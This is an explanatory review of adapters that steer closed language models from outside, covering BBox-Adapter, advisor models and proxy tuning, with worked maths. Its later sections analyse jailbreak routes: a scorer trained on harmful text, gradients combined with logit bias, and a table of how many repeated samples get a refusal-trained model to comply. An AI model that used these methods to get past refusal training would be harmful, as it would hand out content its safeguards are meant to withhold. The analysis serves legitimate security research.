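# Misuse of Adapters for Closed Language Models, and Jailbreaking Through Gradients, Logits and Fine-Tuning

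## What is an adapter for a closed model, and what misuse did its authors warn of?

A closed language model, such as GPT-4 or Gemini, is one whose developer keeps the weights (the billions of numbers set during training) private. Customers send text to the model through an interface (an API) and get text back. An adapter is a small trained component that changes what a larger model produces. Older adapters are a few extra layers inside the larger model, so installing one requires access to the model's weights.

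Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), a team from Georgia Tech and Accenture, built an adapter that works from outside a closed model. In *BBOX-ADAPTER*, they trained a model of 0.1 to 0.3 billion parameters to score the closed model's candidate answers, so that the best-scoring ones could be kept. They tried it on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then ran the free version of ChatGPT. In the paper's social impact statement, they named two ways someone might abuse the method. Both depend on how a language model chooses its words and how it learns to refuse.

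### From logits to words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary $V$. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. If $\ell_y$ is the logit of token $y$,

$$P(y) = \frac{e^{\ell_y}}{\sum_{y' \in V} e^{\ell_{y'}}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

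If only three words could follow "The sky is", with logits of 2 for "blue", 1 for "grey" and 0 for "clear", the softmax would give them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Some interfaces return such numbers as log-probabilities, which for "blue" would be about −0.41.

Some interfaces also accept a logit bias, a number that the user adds to a token's logit before the softmax. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, write the biases for the whole vocabulary as a vector $\delta$:

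$$P_\delta(y) = \frac{e^{\ell_y + \delta_y}}{\sum_{y' \in V} e^{\ell_{y'} + \delta_{y'}}}$$

Adding a bias of 2 to the logit for "clear" raises its probability from 9% to 42%, level with "blue", and lowers that of "grey" to 16%. The model's weights don't change. Adding the same number to every logit would have no effect, because the extra factor cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction.

### Gradients, fine-tuning and refusals

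Training changes the weights. It needs a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the wanted one, and it needs the gradient of that loss, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. One step of training moves the weights $w$ a little way against the gradient:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \, \nabla_w L(w)$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Suppose the wanted word after "The sky is" were "clear", and the loss were the negative log-probability of that word. The slopes of the loss with respect to the three logits would then be +0.67 for "blue", +0.24 for "grey" and −0.91 for "clear". A step against these slopes lowers the scores for "blue" and "grey" and raises the score for "clear". The training software works the slopes back through every layer to find how each weight contributed,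 which only someone who holds the weights can do. One can also take a gradient with respect to the input, which shows how a score would respond to a change in the input text.

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned to produce general text. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, defines it as any update of the parameters that fits a model to a later purpose. This includes methods that update every weight and methods that use less compute by training only a small add-on. LoRA, the best known of the methods that train an add-on, trains a pair of small matrices whose product adjusts a large one.

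The definition also covers refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of the answers they want, then on human judgements of its answers. Because refusals come from fine-tuning, more fine-tuning can change them. Li and colleagues call such a change "safety alignment drift", whether the model becomes more likely to answer harmful requests or to decline harmless ones.

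Refusal training makes a refusal very likely and a compliant answer very unlikely. It cannot make the compliant answer impossible, because a softmax never outputs an exact zero, a property that Cohen and colleagues rely on in their proofs. A jailbreak, meaning any method that makes a model give answers its refusal training should prevent, exploits the small probability of compliance that remains.

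### Three levels of access

How a customer can customise a model depends on how much of this machinery the provider exposes. Sun and colleagues sort the methods into three groups.

| Access | What the user sees | Customisation it allows |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights and output probabilities, and so gradients | Fine-tuning of all weights; LoRA; adapters inserted between layers |
| Grey-box | Output probabilities, no weights | Blending the model's token probabilities with those of a small tuned model, or with examples from a datastore |
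| Black-box | Output text only | Rewriting prompts; an outside adapter that chooses among outputs |

Other writers define these access levels differently. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) include some of a model's internal activations in grey-box access, along with log-probabilities. They reserve gradients and fine-tuning for white-box access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current third-party evaluations have only black-box access.

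The scheme fits two features of real interfaces badly. The first is a fine-tuning service, through which a provider trains its closed model further on data the customer uploads. The customer can change the weights, as with white-box access, but never sees them, as with black-box access. The second is logit bias, which fits badly because the three levels describe what a user can read, and a logit bias is something the user supplies. Cohen and colleagues call their method for learning a logit bias black-box, but their formula divides by the probability the model gave each sampled token, so under the stricter definition it needs grey-box access.

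Grey-box access can also be partial. When Sun and colleagues wrote, OpenAI's chat interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each position. Since October 2023, OpenAI had been phasing out an older feature that let users look up the probabilities of a text they supplied. Sun and colleagues judged five tokens too few to reconstruct a distribution over the whole vocabulary, so they classed GPT-3.5 as black-box. That was reasonable for their purpose, though the interface still revealed part of the distribution.

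*Diff Mining* (2026), a study of how to detect what a model was fine-tuned for, notes that the cutoff varies between providers. It can also vary between one company's models. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat interface, says that support for parameters differs by model, particularly among newer reasoning models (those that work through intermediate steps before answering). In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user quotes the error to expect from models in the GPT-5 series, which says that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models".

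### Why anyone wants an outside adapter

Most reasons for customising a closed model are ordinary. Cohen and colleagues mention shorter reasoning, stricter formatting and better accuracy on small, confidential in-house datasets. A fine-tuning service can in principle provide all of these, so the case for an outside adapter depends on the service's drawbacks. Sun and colleagues criticise fine-tuning services on transparency, privacy and cost.

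Microsoft's Azure service for fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo let the researchers adjust three settings and gave them little information about what happened inside. They fine-tuned the model three times on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, at roughly $200 each time. The resulting models solved 66.7%, 67.8% and 69.9% of the problems, compared with 67.5% for the original model. The training curves looked much alike, and the researchers could not tell what to change.

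The adapter is much cheaper to train than a fine-tuned model and somewhat cheaper to use. Fine-tuning through Azure cost $153 for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that call for unstated reasoning steps, and $216.50 for GSM8K, while training the adapter cost $3.48 and $11.58. The paper's headline claim that training is 31 times cheaper matches the average of the two ratios. Answering a thousand StrategyQA questions cost $5.37 with the adapter, $7.50 with the fine-tuned model and $0.41 with the plain one. The adapter costs more to use than the plain model because the closed model must write many candidates for each answer the adapter keeps.

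The argument that adapters keep sensitive training data, such as patients' files, from the provider is only partly right. The adapter is trained by comparing good answers with answers sampled from the closed model, so the provider still receives the training questions, even if it never receives the correct answers. A hospital whose questions quote patients' files would gain little privacy.

For OpenAI's customers there is now a simpler reason: the company is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of products it is retiring, organisations that had never used the service could no longer start from 7 May 2026. Active existing customers will be unable to create new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027.

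### The two warnings

Sun and colleagues describe adaptation as a move from a source domain, the kind of text a model already produces, to a target domain, the kind of text the adapter learns to favour. The target domains in their main experiments were correct maths solutions, sound reasoning about everyday facts, truthful answers and answers to science questions, but the procedure does not require the target to be benign.

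This is why they first warn that someone with bad intentions might "engineer a detrimental target domain and accumulate injurious and toxic content for ...". They acknowledge that closed models tend not to produce such text, but think an adapter could still get a model to produce it. The attack would consist only of choosing harmful training data, and the software would be the same as for maths homework.

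The second warning is that an attacker could jailbreak the closed model by using gradient information from the adapter, together with that model's logit biases, to get past its refusals. The statement says that "prior works" have pointed out this risk, but it cites none of them. The paper's reference list contains no work on jailbreaking either, so a reader cannot trace the claim to any evidence.

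The warning is also odd for this method. BBox-Adapter sends no logit biases to the closed model and needs no probabilities from it. Its gradients describe how the adapter's own score and loss change with the adapter's own weights. The closed model is a fixed term in the equations and is never differentiated. For the warning to come true, an adapter's gradients would have to carry useful information about when a different, much larger model refuses. They may, but the paper gives no argument that they do.

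The main experiments also do not test either warning. They measure accuracy on the four question sets and include no harmful requests. The closest they come to testing safety is TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, and the team's prompt for it instructed the model to avoid harmful content.

An appendix does report one test on toxic text, but its aim was to reduce toxicity. The team trained the adapter on 2,000 samples from ToxiGen, a collection of hateful statements about demographic groups, to steer a model away from continuing them with similar text. On 500 test samples, the share of outputs that an automatic classifier judged toxic fell from 41.9% to 20.6%.

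This is decent evidence that an outside adapter can greatly change how toxic a model's output is. It is much weaker evidence that an adapter can steer a closed model towards harm. The model tested was Mixtral-8x7B, whose weights are public, in a pre-trained version that had not been through refusal training. It produced toxic text about two times in five, so the adapter had plenty of acceptable candidates to choose from. Someone steering a closed model towards harm would start from one that declines most harmful requests.

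Both warnings are informed conjecture. Repeating the original set-up to check them is no longer straightforward, because OpenAI set shutdown dates in September and October 2026 for the last GPT-3.5 Turbo versions on its own interface. A new test would have to use a newer model, whose refusal training may differ.

### Three routes to the same end

The warnings lump together methods that have little in common technically. Some methods, such as BBox-Adapter, steer the closed model from outside. The model's weights and refusal training don't change, and the adapter only influences which of the model's possible outputs the user gets. The provider sees only requests for text, perhaps an unusual number of them.

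An attacker can also exploit signals the interface exposes, such as log-probabilities, or inputs it accepts, such as a logit bias. If the interface doesn't expose gradients, the attacker may compute them on a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the closed one. Much of this approach depends on interface decisions that the provider can reverse.

Neither warning covers fine-tuning through the provider, which Sun and colleagues discuss only as the expensive alternative to their adapter. It belongs with the other two methods because it serves the same customers and can be misused in the same way, and because it is the only one of the three that changes the closed model's weights, where its refusals are encoded. The provider can also inspect more, because it receives the training data and keeps the finished model.

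Evidence about one route does not automatically apply to another. The survey by Li and colleagues, for instance, covers attackers who can only upload data to a fine-tuning service and observe the results. It deliberately leaves out attacks that update no parameters, which excludes most of what an outside adapter does. It also discusses malicious adapters that people share online, but there "adapter" has its older meaning of an add-on to the weights of an open model. A finding that such an add-on can carry a hidden fault, or that further training weakens refusals, is not evidence that a scorer on the customer's own computer could do the same to a model whose weights it never changes.

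## How does an outside adapter steer a model it cannot open?

An outside adapter can act on a closed model's input or output text. BBox-Adapter acts on the output by choosing among candidate sentences the model generates. Other adapters add advice to the prompt or, where the interface returns probabilities, adjust the choice of each token.

### Reweighting the model's own answers

Sun and colleagues start from a formula for the output they would like to get. Let $x$ be a question, $y$ a possible answer, $p_{\text{LLM}}(y|x)$ the probability that the closed model gives this answer, and $g(x,y)$ the adapter's score for it. The adapted distribution is

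$$p(y|x) = p_{\text{LLM}}(y|x)\,\frac{e^{g(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} p_{\text{LLM}}(y'|x)\, e^{g(x,y')}$$

The adapter multiplies the closed model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's score. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Take a maths problem about 12 boxes of 8 pencils plus 5 loose ones. Suppose the closed model has three candidates for its first step, and a trained adapter gives the correct one a score of 2. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39, the sums come out like this:

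| Candidate step | Closed model's probability | Score | Probability × $e^{\text{score}}$ | Adapted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 12 and 8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Restate the question | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Multiply 12 by 8 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.45 |

The fourth column adds up to 1.64, which is $Z$. The correct step was the least likely and is now the most likely. The two wrong steps keep their two-to-one ratio because their scores are equal.

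Here $Z$ is easy to compute because there are only three candidates. For real answers it is infeasible to compute, because the sum runs over every text the model could write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. A black-box user also doesn't see the probability of any of them. Sun and colleagues therefore needed ways to train and use the adapter that avoid both $Z$ and $p_{\text{LLM}}$.

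### Training the scorer

The usual way to fit such a model is to raise the probability of the target answers directly, but that requires $Z$, since a high score only means something relative to the scores of all other answers. The team instead trained the adapter on a kind of identity parade. They mixed one answer from the target domain with several that the closed model had written, and trained the adapter to pick out the target. The probability it assigns to answer $k$ being the target is a softmax over the scores:

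$$P(k \text{ is the target}) = \frac{e^{g(x,y_k)}}{\sum_j e^{g(x,y_j)}}$$

$Z$ cancels because it is the same for every answer to a given question. The closed model's probabilities cancel too. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the target. If there are four answers with equal scores, the adapter gives the target a probability of 25% and the loss is 1.39. If the target scores 3 and the others score 0, the probability rises to 87% and the loss falls to 0.14.

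This ranking loss, a form of noise-contrastive estimation, is lowest when $e^{g}$ is proportional to $p_{\text{data}}/p_{\text{LLM}}$, the ratio of an answer's probability in the target data to its probability under the closed model. Substituting that ratio into the formula for the adapted distribution cancels $p_{\text{LLM}}$ and leaves $p_{\text{data}}$, so a perfect scorer would make the combined system's output distribution match that of the target data exactly. Real scorers are imperfect, but the ratio shows that they learn how the target text differs from one particular model's output.

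The adapter's training loss had a large effect on accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 66.6% on StrategyQA without an adapter. Accuracy fell to 61.5% with an adapter that was trained to guess masked words in the target text and used those guesses as scores. The same small adapter trained with the ranking loss raised accuracy to 71.6%.

A fixed set of wrong answers would soon make the task too easy, and the adapter would latch onto superficial patterns. The training therefore runs in rounds:

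1. The closed model and the current adapter together produce several candidate answers to each training question.
2. A judge compares the candidates with the positive example from the previous round and keeps the best. The judge can be a person, a stronger model or a check against the reference answer.
3. The remaining candidates become the new negative examples, and the adapter trains on the updated sets.

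As the adapter improves, the wrong answers it has to tell apart from the right ones improve too. A penalty on large scores keeps the training stable. On StrategyQA, an untrained adapter made the system worse than the plain model, because its random scores misdirected the search. After one round of training, the system overtook the plain model, and its accuracy kept improving over the next few rounds.

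### Choosing sentence by sentence

Once trained, the adapter guides a beam search, which develops several partial answers in parallel. The closed model writes a few possible first sentences, the adapter scores them, and the software keeps the best, three by default. The closed model then writes several continuations of each, the adapter scores the longer answers, and the software again keeps the best. The user gets the complete answer with the highest score.

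One of the paper's examples is a word problem about an airport with two planes. The second plane makes 44 trips a day, half as many as the first. Three quarters of the first plane's flights go to Greece, and the rest are split equally between France and Germany. GPT-3.5 Turbo on its own assumed that the first plane made four flights to Greece, and concluded that one went to France. With the adapter, the search kept a path that began by doubling 44 to get 88 flights. Three quarters of 88 is 66, which leaves 22 flights, so 11 go to France. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote all of these sentences, and the adapter only ranked them above the alternatives.

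The search only approximates the formula. It ranks candidates by $g$ alone, and the closed model's probabilities matter only because likely sentences turn up more often among the samples. In the pencil example, a search that kept a single best step would choose multiplication whenever it appeared at least once. The chance of that is 27% with three samples, 47% with six and 88% with twenty. The formula gives 45%, so with more than about six samples the search favours the adapter's preference more strongly than the formula does. A step with a probability of one in a thousand would appear in only 0.3% of sets of three samples, however highly the adapter would score it.

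### What the adapter achieved

For each task, the team reported the better of a smaller and a larger adapter. The figures below come from their strongest version, which used reference answers and the candidates GPT-4 preferred as positive examples.

| Question set | GPT-3.5 Turbo | With adapter | Fine-tuned through Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 67.51% | 74.28% | 69.94% |
| StrategyQA (unstated reasoning steps) | 66.59% | 72.27% | 76.86% |
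| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 77.00% | 83.60% | 95.00% |
| ScienceQA (science) | 72.90% | 79.40% | 79.00% |

The gains are similar across four different tasks, which makes a fluke unlikely, although some of the tests were small. StrategyQA's test set has 229 questions, so the adapter's gain there is 13 more correct answers. The TruthfulQA test used only 100 questions. An adapter trained on GPT-4's preferences alone scored 73.50% on GSM8K, so reference answers were almost unnecessary for maths.

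The adapter scored clearly higher than the provider's fine-tuning on maths, clearly lower on StrategyQA and TruthfulQA, and about the same on science. A second comparison suggests that access to the weights is an advantage. The open model Mixtral-8x7B scored 59.9% on StrategyQA. Adding an outside adapter raised this to about 66%, while training the same number of parameters inside the model with LoRA raised it to between 74% and 76%. Tripling the outside adapter's size didn't improve its score.

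The adapter's main advantage is still its low training cost, but on GSM8K it also cost less than half as much to use as the fine-tuned model. A thousand answers cost $12.46 with the adapter, $28.30 with the fine-tuned model and $1.22 with the plain one. In a cheaper version, the closed model writes complete answers and the adapter picks one. That version cost $3.10 and scored 71.13%.

Because an adapter only reads text, its owner can attach it to another model without retraining. Sun and colleagues tried adapters trained on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers on Mixtral and on davinci-002, an older OpenAI model. On TruthfulQA, accuracy rose by 9.3 points for Mixtral and 5 for davinci-002. On StrategyQA, the gains were 4.1 and 15.4 points. On GSM8K, they were less than 0.2 points for both.

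These results only partly support the paper's claim that a tuned adapter works on other models "in a plug-and-play manner". The largest gain was on yes-or-no questions, where the starting accuracy of 44.2% was below chance, so part of it may reflect a preference for answers that end in a clear yes or no. The failure on maths is stronger evidence against the claim, because Mixtral solved nearly half the problems unaided and must often have had a correct solution among its candidates. An adapter that has learned to spot GPT-3.5's mistakes may not recognise another model's, though the team didn't test that explanation.

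### The ceiling on selection

Even a perfect scorer can only choose among the answers that the closed model proposes. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) states this limit formally. For each question, let $H$ be 1 if at least one candidate is correct and 0 otherwise. A method that only selects among candidates can be right only when $H$ is 1, so its average accuracy cannot exceed the average of $H$. A better scorer moves accuracy towards this ceiling, but raising the ceiling requires new candidates.

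In one experiment, a model used its criticisms of the first candidate answers to write new ones, then chose again. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the open model Qwen3-32B scored 52.5% with its first answer, 53.0% when it chose among three candidates, and 57.1% when the newly written candidates were added. Adding new candidates beat selection alone in nine of 16 combinations of model and test. On some programming problems, it produced a correct solution after every initial candidate had failed.

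A proof in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) covers the more realistic case of an imperfect scorer. It limits how well any method that works at answering time can do, and the limit depends on coverage, which compares the wanted answers' probabilities with those the base model gives them:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the wanted behaviour and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model's behaviour. If the goal is to always get the multiplication step, which the closed model writes a tenth of the time, $C$ is 10. If the model wrote it once in a thousand attempts, $C$ would be 1,000. The larger $C$ is, the harder it is to get the wanted behaviour by reweighting what the base model already does.

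BBox-Adapter's sentence-level search is less limited than choosing from a fixed set of complete answers. The closed model continues from each sentence the search keeps, so an early choice changes which later sentences are likely. Once the search has kept "the first plane makes 88 flights", the model is much more likely to write the correct next step. This may be why the full search beat the pick-one version by about three points on GSM8K and two on StrategyQA. But the adapter still depends on the closed model to propose a good sentence at each step.

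### Writing advice into the prompt

An adapter can avoid this dependence by changing the text that the closed model reads. In *Matryoshka Pilot* (2024), which shares several authors with BBox-Adapter, a small open model guides a closed one through a task with intermediate instructions. The method beat the best competing methods by an average of 3.2% on reasoning, 7.5% on planning and 5.8% on personalisation.

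That system's small model needed expert examples to start from. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, removed this requirement with a method they call Advisor Models. A small open model, the advisor, reads each question and writes a piece of advice $a$. The software adds the advice to the prompt, and the closed model answers. If $\pi(a|x)$ is the probability that the advisor writes that advice, the probability of an answer becomes

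$$p(y|x) = \sum_a \pi(a|x)\; p_{\text{LLM}}(y|x,a)$$

In BBox-Adapter's formula, the closed model's probabilities stay fixed and the adapter multiplies them. Here, adding advice to the prompt changes the probabilities themselves, so an answer that was very unlikely without the advice can become the expected one.

In a test on book and film reviews, each named user had a preferred length that the prompt did not mention. For a user who wanted ten-word reviews, the advisor invented a preference before training and recommended 500 to 600 words on *Frankenstein*, but after training it recommended eight to ten. A scorer would have struggled here because a model given an ordinary request for a review rarely writes one of ten words for the scorer to pick.

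The advisor learns by reinforcement learning, which needs only a numerical reward for each result. It writes several pieces of advice for the same question, the closed model answers once with each, and a program scores the answers. The training method, group relative policy optimisation, compares each reward $R_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

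If two of eight pieces of advice led to correct answers, those two would get a value of about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. The software then adjusts the advisor's weights to make the words of the successful advice more likely and those of the rest less likely. The gradient passes only through the advisor. The closed model is part of the environment that produces the reward, so the method needs only text from it.

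Asawa and colleagues estimated that training an advisor on 200 examples would take 32,000 calls, which would cost thousands of dollars with a leading model. They therefore trained the advisor with cheap models and then used the finished advisor with expensive ones.

The advisors helped most where the closed model lacked specific knowledge. In translation from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, an advisor raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8 on a measure of overlap with reference translations. A human expert scored 51.6. The same advisor raised the much stronger GPT-5 only from 46.2 to 47.8. On tax calculations, an advisor trained with GPT-4.1 mini raised GPT-5.2's score from 67.2% to 85.6%, though the test had only 25 cases.

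On programming tasks, an advisor trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash cut that model's average number of steps from 19.1 to 14.4 without reducing the share of problems solved. The same advisor cut Gemini 3 Pro's average from 31.7 to 26.3, a 17% reduction. (The paper's abstract gives the reduction for Gemini 3 Pro as 24.6%, but that is the figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash.) An advisor trained with GPT-4o mini also worked on another company's model, raising Claude 4.5 Sonnet's reward on the review-length task from 0.43 to 0.84.

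Advice can also make the closed model less accurate. On the tax problems, an untrained advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%, and training the advisor then raised it to 76.8%. For these problems, the closed model attempted an answer first and the advisor commented on it, which the team found easier for the advisor to learn than advising from scratch. On a standard set of competition maths problems, training the advisor produced no significant gain. The team's explanation is that the closed model already had all the knowledge the advisor could have learned.

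Direct access to the weights again worked better. The team tried both methods on an open model, and reinforcement learning on the model itself raised its Kalamang score from 31.2 to 42.4. Using an advisor less than half the model's size instead raised the score to 39.0, about 70% of that gain.

The approach still helps newer models. In *AdviSD*, Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter advisors on BFCL-v3, which tests how well models use software tools over several turns. Asawa and colleagues' reward-only training raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's score from 57.8% to 61.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 54.9% to 58.9%. Adding a second training signal raised the scores to 67.8% and 63.1%. For this signal, another model proposed better advice after a failed attempt, and the advisor learned from the proposal only where its original advice seemed to have affected the closed model's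 response. Advice from untrained advisors again made both models slightly worse.

An advisor of this kind has to run on every question. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (Sayana, Todi and Jash, 2026) instead trained a small model to find one good prompt for a whole task. The resulting prompts raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 52.5% to 90.1% on Web of Lies, which has puzzles about who is telling the truth, and from 63.3% to 91.3% on Dyck Languages, which tests bracket matching. Both tests had fewer than 50 samples, but gains this large are hard to attribute to chance. On Dyck Languages, the early prompts told the model to act as an expert, and the later ones set out a procedure for checking each step.

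In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to read ten attempts by another model and write a single reusable prompt to correct that model's mistakes. On a set of puzzles, a small open model scored 51.6% with these prompts, compared with 44.8% with prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.4% with prompts by Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 wrote the better prompts on a planning test. This suggests that a small model trained on the results can learn to prompt other models at least as well as some far larger models.

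### Proxy tuning with fewer queries

Where an interface returns log-probabilities, an adapter can act on each token as the closed model writes it. Proxy tuning does this with two copies of a small open model, one tuned on the task and one not. Writing $s$ for the score each model gives a token, the method combines them as

$$s_{\text{final}} = s_{\text{tuned}} + \alpha\,(s_{\text{large}} - s_{\text{untuned}})$$

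where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the large model counts. The small model supplies the task training, and the difference in brackets supplies what the large model knows beyond the small one.

The tuned copy performs better if the large model's scores are included during training, because it then learns to correct the combination in which it will be used. But this requires a query for every training example, and one benchmark used in this research has nearly 393,000. In *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of queries by using a surrogate to predict the large model's scores.

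They used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown value from known values at similar points. For a new input $x_*$, the estimated score is

$$\hat{s}(x_*) = \mathbf{k}_*^{\top}\,(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{s}$$

The vector $\mathbf{s}$ holds the known scores, $\mathbf{k}_*$ holds the new input's similarity to each known input, $K$ holds the known inputs' similarities to one another, and $\sigma^2$ allows for noise. With one known example, no noise and a similarity of 0.8, the estimate is 0.8 times the known score. The method also gives the uncertainty of each estimate.

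To build the surrogate, the software queries the large model on a small set of training examples, skipping any that closely resemble one already in the set. The small model then trains using the surrogate's estimates. If an estimate is too uncertain, the software queries the large model instead.

Across 11 language tasks, the method raised the average accuracy of Llama2-13B, an open model treated as closed for the experiment, from 55.9% to 86.9%. It used 1.38% of the queries that training with the large model's real scores would take, and was slightly more accurate than that approach, which averaged 86.4%.

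The method does save queries, but the 31-point rise is a misleading measure of how much it improves the large model. Llama2-7B, the small model in this experiment, scored 85.3% by itself after ordinary fine-tuning, and combining it with the larger model added only 1.5 points. In the same experiment with two Mistral models, the fine-tuned small model did slightly better alone than the combination. Xie and colleagues were also surprised to find that a surrogate built from just two queries still worked well on one task. They suggest that even a crude surrogate captures the broad structure of the large model's scores. A simpler explanation is that most of the performance came from the small model.

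Their one test on a closed model suggests the same conclusion. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus returned log-probabilities for its five most likely tokens. On 275 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 90.9% alone and 93.5% with a tuned 14-billion-parameter partner, after only 31 training queries. The partner alone scored 92.4%, which is three fewer correct answers than the combination. With a 1.7-billion-parameter partner, the combination got one more question right than Qwen-Plus alone.

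The savings also apply only to training. The formula for $s_{\text{final}}$ contains $s_{\text{large}}$, so every answer still requires the closed model's scores. Five scores were enough for questions with one-word answers like "yes" or "no", but longer text would have far more possible tokens at each position. The method cannot work through an interface that returns no log-probabilities. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026), a more recent paper on trained advisors, notes that proxy tuning needs the large model's output distribution, while an advisor needs only a prompt to write in.

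### What each design can change

| | BBox-Adapter | Advisor Models | Gaussian-process proxy tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on | Sentences the closed model has written | The prompt | The score of each token |
| Needs from the interface | Text | Text | Log-probabilities, in training and for every answer |
| Extra work per answer | Many sampled candidates | One or more pieces of advice, sometimes a second draft | Two small models running alongside |
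| Can change | Which of the model's sentences reach the user | How likely the model is to write any given answer | How likely each token is, among those with visible scores |

The designs also differ in where the new ability comes from. BBox-Adapter scores the closed model's outputs but adds no content, so it suits tasks the closed model can already do some of the time. An advisor can supply facts and instructions the closed model lacks, such as a user's taste in reviews. In proxy tuning, the small model writes part of the answer, and on simple tasks the large model may add little.

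Advice is the easiest of the three to transfer to another model, because any language model can take it as input. A scorer transfers less reliably, as the maths results showed. Proxy tuning requires the small and large models' tokens to correspond, and Xie and colleagues paired Qwen-Plus with smaller models from the same family.

An adapter that works through the prompt has less control than a scorer, because the closed model can disregard its advice, while a scorer's choice is final. For example, when Asawa and colleagues applied an advisor trained on review lengths to maths and programming tests, its irrelevant advice left the closed model's accuracy unchanged. The closed model's refusal training would also apply to advice that asks for something harmful, since the advice arrives as part of an ordinary prompt.

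## What would a harmful target domain achieve, and what limits it?

Sun and colleagues warned that someone could train BBox-Adapter on toxic text. The adapter would then score toxic answers high and refusals low, but the closed model would be no more likely to comply. If every candidate answer from the model were a refusal, the user would get a refusal.

Training on a harmful domain would probably also teach the adapter less than training on maths does. GPT-3.5's wrong solutions looked much like right ones, so the adapter had to learn fine distinctions. A closed model with good refusal training would answer harmful requests mostly with refusals, which look nothing like the target text, so the adapter could reach a low loss by learning only to recognise a refusal. Using it would then be little better than asking the same question many times and reading the replies, which requires no toxic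 corpus.

### How often a compliant answer turns up

Let $p$ be the probability that the closed model complies with a particular harmful request on one try. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ candidates complies is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

A search that keeps three partial answers and samples three continuations of each produces nine candidates. The table compares nine tries with larger numbers of tries.

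| Chance of compliance per try | At least one in 9 | At least one in 100 | At least one in 1,000 | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 9.5% | 63% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.009% | 0.1% | 1% | about 300,000 |

A harmful adapter would therefore work best on models with weak safety training, where it is least needed. If such a model complies one time in five, a person can usually get a harmful answer by asking a few times. A model with strong safety training produces few compliant candidates, and a better scorer can't add more because it only chooses among the candidates it is given.

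Searching sentence by sentence loosens the limit a little because the first round needs only a compliant opening sentence, but the model can still refuse partway through.

Price would not stop an attacker. Sun and colleagues paid $1.22 for a thousand plain answers to maths problems, so 3,000 tries at that rate would cost less than $4. But the provider could notice the attack, because it would receive the same refused request thousands of times.

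The ToxiGen test, in which the adapter made an open model less toxic, suggests that real scorers also fall well short of the ceiling. If every prompt had carried the unadapted model's average risk of 41.9%, a perfect scorer choosing among three candidates would have cut toxicity to 7%, the chance that all three were toxic. The adapter cut it to 20.6%. Either it passed over acceptable candidates, or some prompts produced hardly any. A harmful adapter could face either problem.

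*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026), which describes another way to steer text away from toxicity, similarly warns that someone could run the method in reverse. It adds that this would probably be of little use to anyone malicious, because the method is meant for models that simply continue a text. Such models have had no refusal training to overcome.

### Where independence fails

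Repeated tries at one request are independent in their sampling, because the software makes fresh random draws each time. The candidates in a beam search are less independent, because several share an opening. If all three surviving openings lead towards refusal, their nine continuations are much less likely to succeed than nine fresh tries. If the provider blocks the account after the first hundred tries, the later columns of the table do not apply.

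A subtler problem is that an average rate can hide differences between requests. An average of one in 1,000 could mean that every request has that chance of succeeding, or that the model always complies with one request in 1,000 and never with the rest. With nine tries per request, 0.9% of requests would succeed at least once in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

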